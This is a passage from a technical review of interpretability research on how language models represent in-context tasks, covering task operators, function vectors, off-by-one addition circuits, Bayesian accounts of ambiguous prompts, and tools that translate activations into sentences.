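Here w is the share of the head's attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and b is the demonstrations' contribution to the head's output. Suppose 60% of a head's attention goes to the demonstrations, where the average value is 5. From the remaining tokens alone, the head would output 3. Then w = 0.4 and b = 0.6 · 5 = 3, so the output is 0.4 · 3 + 3 = 4.2.

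This identity follows from the arithmetic of attention and would hold for any stretch of text, so it is not itself evidence about tasks. Empirically, w and b stay similar from one query to the next. Xiong and colleagues averaged them over up to 32 queries and applied the averages in runs without demonstrations. They call these averages a *task operator*. In these runs w and b are fixed, but w multiplies whatever the head computes for the current query.

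They tested four Qwen3 and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks, using eight demonstrations. Two of the tasks were reversing a sequence and removing duplicates from one. The table shows the results for the two largest models, which got almost none of these tasks right without demonstrations or an intervention.

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
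|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, capitals | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, translation | 68.8% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reversing | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, removing duplicates | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, capitals | 100% | 88.3% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 71.1% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversing | 48.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% |
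| Llama-3.1-8B, removing duplicates | 37.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% |

Fixed vectors mostly failed at reversing and removing duplicates, though the function vector did fairly well at removing duplicates in Qwen3-8B. Over ten random sets of demonstrations, the function vector averaged 55.8% on that task and the operator 63.9%, so the exception was not due to a lucky choice of examples.

The operator acts in many more places than the task vector, at every layer and at the tokens of the query, the template (the fixed text around the query) and the answer. Its better results therefore don't show that these tasks need a map instead of a vector. Xiong and colleagues separated these factors in Qwen3-4B. The model reversed 1.6% of sequences correctly with the task vector, 7.8% with the operator applied only at the template's tokens, and 39.1% with the full operator. So most of the gain on reversing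 came from also acting on the query and the answer, not from making the change at the template depend on the input.

Applied separately at the template's tokens, the scaling and the shift each scored 0% on all the word and sequence tasks. From this, the researchers infer that the scaling is essential. That holds for operators of this design but not for vectors in general, since adding a function vector to the same model gave 94.5% on capitals. The shift alone may have failed because changing the output of every head in every layer pushes the model's states too far.

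The operator seems to reproduce the particular effect of the demonstrations, including their weaknesses. On the reversing task in Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over 32 queries instead of 8 lowered the operator's accuracy from 56.3% to 51.6%, closer to the 48.4% the model achieved with demonstrations. On two sets of hard mathematics and science questions, demonstrations barely helped the Llama models, and the operator didn't reliably help either. For Qwen3-8B, the operator raised accuracy on the mathematics set from 19.0% to 50.6%, compared with 61.2% for demonstrations. Scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so some of this gain may come from presenting the answer in the expected form.

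An operator contains a scale and a shift for every head at every kind of position, so it records in detail what the demonstrations do to the model, but it is not a compact state for the task. Its success is evidence that the demonstrations have a stable effect across queries. That effect could still consist of many small adjustments that don't follow from a single rule.

### Models whose task is known

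Nobody can look up the true task state in a pretrained language model to check whether a test has found it. Researchers can get closer to such a check by training small models from scratch on problems they define themselves, such as fitting a function to data. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reviews this approach. Dong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that task vectors emerge in small transformers trained on synthetic data, so these vectors do not depend on the many relations that a language model learns from text.

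Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning*, trained small linear-attention transformers to predict

*y = θ · x + noise*

The hidden vector θ is the task, and it changes from prompt to prompt. Information about the examples could reach the query only through a limited set of numbers, each averaged over all the examples. Together, these numbers are the model's function vector. Raj and Reddy compared a one-layer model that collects all the numbers at once with a deeper model that collects one per layer.

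When θ came from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the two models did equally well. In that case, the value of one number never changes which number would be most useful next. In the other version, the possible tasks formed a tree, where eight levels of two-way branches give 2⁸ = 256 tasks. The deeper model did better on this version because each layer could use what earlier layers had found to choose the next branch to examine, as a player does in twenty questions. It still did worse than a strategy Raj and Reddy worked out by hand.

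To check this explanation, they ran the deeper model on examples of one task but, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced its keys (which determine what each layer collects) with keys from a run on another task. The error grew most when the two tasks separated near the root of the tree and the replacement began early, and it hardly changed when the tasks were close neighbours or the replacement began late. The model computes its keys from the function vector, so this is good evidence that it uses the partial result to guide its next step.

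However, the experiment did not move the function vector, so it does not test transfer directly. The model also had to rely on a function vector because the design gave the query no other access to the examples, whereas an ordinary language model can go back to its examples at every layer. The experiment may be more useful for what it suggests about when to take the vector. If language models also narrow down the task in stages, a vector from one middle layer might identify only a family of tasks, and a transfer could fail because the researcher took the vector too early.

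### Negation in unfamiliar sentences

Another way to test for a rule is to combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat". Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this ability *systematicity*. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B for it, using sentences from reviews.

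In one kind of task, the model had to find the negating word, such as "not". In the other, it had to identify the word's scope, which is the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The test sentences had different combinations of words from the demonstrations, although the models may have seen the reviews in training.

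Yanaka and Yamamoto inserted function vectors and task vectors into prompts without demonstrations. They scored only the sentences the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. For finding the negating word, the best accuracy was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For finding its scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to about 50%, depending on the model, the answer format and the kind of vector. They conclude that a usable vector forms for finding the negating word, but much less readily for finding its scope.

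The first result may not involve a rule. Always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the sentences, and the models scored only 62.0% and 64.3% with demonstrations. If a model had answered "not" every time, every sentence that passed the filter would have "not" as its answer, and a vector that promoted this one word would score 100%. A fairer test would score the vector only on sentences whose negating word is "no" or "n't".

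The failure on scope is also ambiguous. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be hard to restore, or that the models may have a poor grasp of scope. When the models had to give only the last word of the scope, GPT-J scored 24.5% with demonstrations and Qwen3-4B scored 32.6%, whereas always giving the last word of the sentence would have scored 56.9%. Researchers cannot expect to extract a good vector for a task the model performs this badly.

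### Adding one to every sum

Testing a rule that is unlikely to have appeared in training makes it harder for a vector to produce the right answer just by pointing to a stored relation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) uses *off-by-one addition*, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the answer should be 7. The paper describes the task as likely unseen or very rare in training data, which is plausible, although "2+2=5" is a well-known phrase.

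Six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters all learned the task to some degree and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 (14 billion) were nearly perfect with eight examples. Ye and colleagues kept the correct answer out of the examples so the models could not copy it.

They then traced the extra step in Gemma-2 9B, using single-digit sums. Their account of it has three stages:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=3", the model already expects "2". Heads at the next token, "3", look back at the "=" and register the difference.
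2. At the final "=" in "3+3=", other heads attend to the earlier answers, retrieve this difference and write "+1" into the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call them *function induction heads*.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

The second stage resembles an induction head, except that it carries a change instead of a token. To test it, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs the same heads gave on a prompt of ordinary sums. With 16 examples, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The result is unusually clear because the model lost the new rule but could still add.

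They also added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which contain no addition. One head promoted the digit one higher than the input, another promoted all larger digits, and others suppressed the input itself or the digit below it. The combined output of nine heads favoured the next digit. A single demonstration in a linear transformer could not do this, because its output would point in the same direction for every input. As in any transfer test, the added outputs must still come from prompts with other sums.

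So the heads together seem to carry an operation that works across digits, though no single head carries all of it. Adding one is familiar to any language model, but the model had to learn from the prompt to apply it after an ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues report that the same mechanism helps with other altered tasks, including multiple-choice questions with shifted answers, Caesar ciphers and addition in base 8. They also found the three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, though the signals for the last group were weaker in Mistral.

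In Llama-2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified are all below layer 20. A function vector built from those earlier heads would leave out the heads that add one, so if it failed on this task, that would not show that the model lacked the rule.

A stricter test of generality would apply the operation to different symbols. Researchers could take the heads' outputs from sums, add them to a prompt such as "B=B, C=", and check whether the model answers "D". They should fix the layer, the strength and the score that counts as success before running the test, because a search over many settings could find one that happens to favour the next letter.

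## Finding out which task is represented when the prompt fits several

Suppose a prompt reads "apple: a; orange: o; igloo: i; tulip:". The three completed pairs fit both the task of giving a word's first letter and the task of giving its first vowel, but the answer for "tulip" is "t" under the first task and "u" under the second. A researcher may find a state that makes the model continue such lists and still not know which task the state represents.

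### Building a prompt that two rules fit

To build such a prompt, a researcher picks two rules, such as "give the first letter" and "give the first vowel", and sorts possible inputs by whether the rules agree on them. Words that begin with a vowel become the demonstrations, because both rules give the same output. Words that begin with a consonant become the queries. "Tulip" is a better query than "table", because the prompt already contains "a" as an output, and a model that merely copied it for "table" would seem to follow the vowel rule.

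The researcher also has to check that the model can apply each rule to the queries when the demonstrations exclude the other, as in "river: r; lemon: l" for first letters and "river: i; lemon: e" for first vowels. Otherwise, a preference for "t" might only mean that the model is bad at finding vowels, which is a real risk because models process tokens, not letters. Recording the probability of every other answer is also useful, since a high probability for one of them would suggest a third rule.

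Prompts made of factual examples can be ambiguous in the same way. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The answer could be Washington, the capital, or New York, the largest city. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals.

A researcher could also average the model's states over many clear prompts like these for each rule, then check which average is closer to the state from the ambiguous prompt. Transferring that state to bare prompts is a more direct test. If the state from "apple: a; orange: o; igloo: i" makes the model answer "tulip", "river" and "lemon" with "u", "i" and "e", the state carries the vowel rule. The answers "t", "r" and "l" would be weaker evidence for the first-letter rule, because a state that encoded only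 "answer with one letter" might produce them too.

### Inferring the task from the demonstrations

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning amounts to Bayesian inference about a hidden task that all the demonstrations share. For the two letter tasks, Bayes' rule is

*P(letter | pairs) = P(letter) · P(pairs | letter) / [P(letter) · P(pairs | letter) + P(vowel) · P(pairs | vowel)]*

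P(letter) is the *prior*, the probability of the first-letter task before the model has read any demonstrations. P(pairs | letter) is how probable the demonstrations would be if that were the task. Dividing the result for one task by the result for the other gives a simpler rule for each new pair:

*new odds = old odds × P(pair | letter) / P(pair | vowel)*

For example, suppose the first-letter task starts with a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that demonstrations sometimes contain mistakes, so that when the two tasks disagree about a word, a demonstration of either task shows that task's answer 90% of the time and the other task's answer 10% of the time. Three demonstrations then change the odds as follows.

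| Demonstration | Odds multiplied by | Odds of first letter against first vowel | Probability of first letter | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 80% | 1.39 |
| apple: a | 1 | 4 | 80% | 1.39 |
| tulip: u | 1/9 | 0.44 | 31% | −0.81 |
| river: i | 1/9 | 0.05 | 5% | −3.01 |

"Apple: a" is equally probable under both tasks, so it doesn't change their probabilities. After three such pairs, the probability of the first-letter task would still be 80%. On this account, ambiguous prompts are useful because the answers reveal the model's prior. For the query "lemon", the model should give "l" a probability of 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 74% and "e" a probability of 26%.

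An instruction such as "give the first vowel" is also evidence about the task, and one strong piece of it. Tong and colleagues call an instruction correct for a task if it is more probable under that task than under any other. They prove that the influence of a template's wording should generally shrink exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, except when the prompt attaches different wrong instructions to different demonstrations.

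### Several tasks in one set of probabilities

If a model is uncertain about the task, it should divide its probability between the possible tasks' answers. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested this by mixing clear examples of different tasks in one prompt. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B were given 20 examples of each task in random order, and the researchers measured the probability of each task's answer to the query. In one prompt, the tasks were to write a sum in digits or in one of three languages. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11% to the four correct answers.

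In all four sets of tasks, every model gave substantial probability to the answers to at least two tasks. The models were also biased towards some tasks, since equal numbers of examples of each task rarely produced equal probabilities. In one set, the tasks were to give a word's first or last letter, in upper or lower case. All three models gave the last letter almost no probability, and much of the probability went to answers that fitted none of the tasks.

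These results support the idea that a model can represent several possible tasks at once, but they don't fit Xie and colleagues' account exactly. If a single task lies behind all the demonstrations, even a small majority should strongly favor one task. With 24 examples of one task and 16 of another, and the 9-to-1 evidence from the table above, the odds would be 9⁸ to one, or about 43 million to one, in favor of the first. But when Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to retrieve one character from a string of eight, using prompts that never mixed tasks, its probabilities on mixed prompts roughly followed the proportions of the examples. The model seems to have averaged over the examples rather than inferred a common task.

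Xiong, Cai and colleagues also looked at task vectors in Llama-3 8B. In a two-dimensional projection, vectors from mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that reflected the mixture. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model assign probability to both tasks' answers. However, it also produced more irrelevant answers than a mixed prompt did, and the probabilities followed the weights less closely. They conclude that averaging task vectors is enough to produce the effect but does not fully explain it. Once the model has produced the first token of an answer, it tends to continue with only one of the tasks.

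### Demonstrations and steering as changes to one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues bring demonstrations and interventions on activations into one equation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. *Steering* means adding a multiple of some vector to the model's activations. Their vector was the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. They propose that

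*log-odds of the concept = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m*

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of demonstrations and m is the strength of the steering. The exponent makes each additional demonstration count for less than the one before. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds reach zero after 16 demonstrations, because √16 = 4. If steering adds 2, they reach zero after 4. A small change to the prompt or the steering can therefore abruptly change the behaviour of a model near the threshold.

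The main experiments used personas rather than input-output tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to 128 answers that a narcissist, for example, might give to yes-or-no questions, and then answered a new question. After the researchers fitted the four constants, the equation predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. It also worked for the flipped financial-news labels mentioned earlier.

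The fit is impressive, but it is not very specific evidence for a belief. With two possible answers, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores the model feeds into the softmax. Any process in which demonstrations and steering each add to that difference would produce similar S-shaped curves. Half of each persona's answers were "no", so the vector cannot simply have favoured "yes", and something related to the persona must have changed. But the equation only adds a constant for steering, and that constant could equally be counted as extra evidence or as a change to the prior. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model implements the update, and they note that they tested only two-way choices and fitted averages rather than individual answers.

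There is a more general reason why Bayes-like behaviour does not show that a model stores the task. The probability of an answer is

*P(answer | pairs, query) = P(pairs, query, answer) / P(pairs, query)*

and no term in this formula refers to a task. Training pushes a language model towards good estimates of the left-hand side. If hidden tasks generated much of the training text, good estimates will look like inference about tasks, whether or not the model ever computes the probability of a task. A system that went back to every demonstration for each query could give the same answers.

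Evidence of a stored variable would have to come from the activations. Researchers could look for a quantity that behaves like the log-odds in the table above. It should stay the same after "apple: a", fall after "tulip: u" and have the same value for every query. Changing it should shift the answers to all queries by about the amount Bayes' rule predicts.

### Which parts of the rule did the model recover?

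The alternatives so far have been whole tasks, but a model might also get part of a rule right. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) built artificial rules with separate components and asked models to state them. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high. A rule might label an input positive if the first attribute is at least medium *and* the fifth is at most medium. Other rules required any one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them. The models were told which of these three forms the rule took, but had to work out the relevant attributes, their permitted levels and, for the third form, the minimum number.

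The prompts contained 100 or 200 examples. The researchers listed every possible rule and confirmed that all the 200-example prompts, and 47 of the 48 prompts with 100 examples, fitted only one. Ambiguity therefore can't explain the models' failures, although it could explain a failure on "apple: a".

Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters labelled new inputs correctly 67–83% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Applying the rules the models stated to the same inputs gave only 50–63% accuracy. No model ever named exactly the right set of attributes. On average, they listed 6.6–7.5 attributes, which is nearly all of them. The stated rule gave the wrong label for 32–39% of the inputs that the same model had labelled correctly.

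Liu and colleagues also told the models parts of the rule. Naming the relevant attributes helped with "and" rules, where models then recovered 19% to 84% of the rules, but hardly at all with the others. Giving both the attributes and their levels raised recovery to at least 81% for "and" and "or" rules, but those two components and the known form make up the whole rule, so the model only had to repeat them. A more informative result is that models often failed when the researchers added one wrong level to each attribute. Recovery of "or" rules fell to between 0% and 38%, even though the demonstrations contradicted the extra levels.

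The paper argues that decoding task information from a model's activations does not show which components of the rule the model has recovered, whether it has added irrelevant ones, or whether the prompt identified a single rule. This argument applies to most of the probing experiments in this report. For example, a probe that separates "first vowel" prompts from translation prompts might detect only that the task is to give some letter of the word, and not whether the model represents that the letter must be a vowel.

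That is a sound objection to reading too much into a probe, but asking the model to state the rule has a similar weakness, because the stated rule may not be what produced the labels. The long lists of attributes could be bad reports of a good rule, or fairly accurate reports of a model that compares each new input with earlier ones on every attribute. Such a model would label many inputs correctly without isolating the relevant attributes. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing one irrelevant attribute of an input and checking whether the model's label changes.

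### Asking the model what it is doing

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) checked the rules that models stated against how the models behaved. They gave models lists of words labelled true or false according to rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". To check that a model followed the intended rule, they also tested it on altered inputs, such as "parisian" in place of "paris". They counted a model's explanation as correct if it predicted the model's labels on a wide range of ordinary and altered inputs.

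On the three rules that each model classified best, GPT-3 labelled about 90% of the altered inputs correctly but explained the rule correctly only 7% of the time. GPT-4 explained it correctly 72% of the time. A version of GPT-3 trained to more than 90% accuracy on ten rules failed to state the rule in all 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never explained seven of the ten rules correctly.

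Most of this work dates from June 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The later results from Liu and colleagues, with newer models and harder rules, suggest that the gap has not disappeared. They may also explain why the trained GPT-3 failed completely. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to state rules, it recovered 96% of them, but its accuracy at labelling inputs dropped from 64% to 50%, which is chance. Training on both tasks raised both scores above 95%. A model can therefore state a rule correctly without being able to apply it, and training on one kind of output can destroy the ability to produce the other.

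Models may also hold information that prompting does not bring out. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied which words a reader stresses when reading aloud. A linear probe on the open-weight model Qwen3.8 27B classified the emphasis of 66.7% of words correctly. When asked directly, the model scored 62.0% even with 500 examples in the prompt, no better than giving each word its most common label. The probe had an advantage in learning the labelling scheme because it had learned from far more labelled sentences, but the gap remained after the researchers recalibrated the model's answers.

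A wrong description of the task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a task state. A correct description is also weak evidence that it has one, because the model could work out the description by rereading the prompt.

### Stating the task before answering

If a model writes "the rule is to give the first vowel" before it answers "e" for "lemon", that sentence becomes part of the prompt and works like an instruction. The answer may then depend on the sentence and not on any state that the demonstrations produced. A researcher can test this by changing the sentence to "the rule is to give the first letter" before the model answers. If the answer becomes "l", the model was using the sentence.

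Written reasoning does not reliably produce a correct statement of the rule either. Liu and colleagues found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor repeated self-correction consistently improved the rules models stated, even when the prompt named the relevant attributes. In the earlier experiments with GPT-3, reasoning before each label did not significantly improve the labels. Both experiments used models not specifically trained to produce long reasoning, so newer reasoning models may do better.

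### Translating activations into sentences

Instead of asking the model, a researcher can ask a second model to describe the first one's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such a system at Anthropic. One copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives a single activation and writes a description. Another, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check the description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training therefore rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions:

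*variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)*

The trained systems reached 0.6–0.8, where 1 is perfect. A description could in principle distinguish "the first letter of each word" from "the first vowel of each word", unlike the logit lens, which gives single words.

But the training method gives little reason to trust such a fine distinction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that reconstruction does not penalise a false statement if the reconstructor would produce the same activation without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, when a text is about a dynasty, the description may name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen,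 2026), standard training makes descriptions better at predicting the model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that long training can lower performance on some tests of whether the descriptions reveal hidden information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the experiment most relevant to ambiguous prompts. The experiment tested whether descriptions could be used to pick out a true account of an activation from alternatives. The true account was picked in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were accounts of other activations. It was picked in only 56–64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, when the alternatives were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims. "First letter" and "first vowel" differ by one claim,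 so this is the kind of distinction that the descriptions handle badly.

The verbalizer's descriptions may also fail to identify the task because, before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the verbalizer to summarise the text that led up to each activation. A description that mentions "a list of words and their vowels" may summarise the prompt without revealing what the model is about to do with it.

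In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use a *Jacobian lens* to estimate which concepts an activation makes the model ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the result as a reportable part of the model's representations in a band of intermediate layers. Task vectors also tend to work best in intermediate layers, so an interesting test would be whether the lens finds "vowel" there before the model answers "tulip:".

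If "vowel" appeared, that would be better evidence than a match with the vocabulary, because the lens measures effects on the output. But the lens averages those effects over many contexts, and the average may not describe what the activation does in this prompt. If "vowel" did not appear, the model might still use a task state that it cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues argue that models cannot report most of their processing.

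### Predicting the model's mistakes and changing them

Misrepresentation, the third of Harding's conditions, requires that a state can be wrong about the prompt's task. Testing for it takes a prompt with only one reasonable reading, so that a wrong answer is clearly wrong. Take "apple: a; tulip: u; river: i; lemon:". The correct answer is "e", but suppose the model sometimes answers "l", as if the task were to give the first letter. A researcher could then proceed as follows:

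1. Collect average states for several tasks, such as first vowel, first letter and last letter, from clear prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. Run the model on new vowel prompts with a dummy query such as "cloud", and record which task's average its state is closest to.
3. Use this to predict how the model will answer "lemon" after the same demonstrations.
4. Replace the part of the state that distinguishes the predicted task with the corresponding part for another task, and see whether the answer changes to match.

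Without the dummy query, the state might already contain "l", in which case predicting the mistake would only show that the model had chosen its answer. The predictions also have to be more accurate than predictions based only on the demonstrations and how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

For the last step, turning one mistake into another is more convincing than correcting it. Many disturbances might make "e" more probable, since the demonstrations already favour it. But if the state for first letters is behind the answer "l", replacing it with the state for last letters should produce "n". The possible results have different explanations:

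| State before the answer | Answer | After inserting the last-letter state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | "l" | "n" | The state misrepresented the task and caused the mistake. |
| First letter | "l" | still "l" | The state is readable, but this answer did not depend on it. |
| First vowel | "l" | "n" | The state was right and can influence the answer, but the mistake arose later. |
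| First vowel | "l" | still "l" | The mistake came from elsewhere, and there is no sign that the model used the state. |

A result of "still 'l'" is evidence only if the same replacement works on prompts that the model answers correctly. Otherwise the intervention may just have been too weak.

Existing experiments cover parts of this procedure. In Yang and colleagues' Hwasong-6 experiment, the heads for the wrong task were more active, but the researchers did not suppress them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to the prediction step with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, that language appeared in descriptions of the model's activations well before the model switched to it. But the researchers chose these transcripts because the model had switched. To count as prediction,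 the descriptions would also have to leave out other languages when the model went on to answer in English.

The researchers tried the intervention step on a different problem, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's state at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering succeeded only about half the time. This experiment changed a planned word rather than a task, and the original word was not a mistake. But the same kind of edit, from "first letter" to "last letter", could be tried on a model that is about to answer "lemon" with "l".
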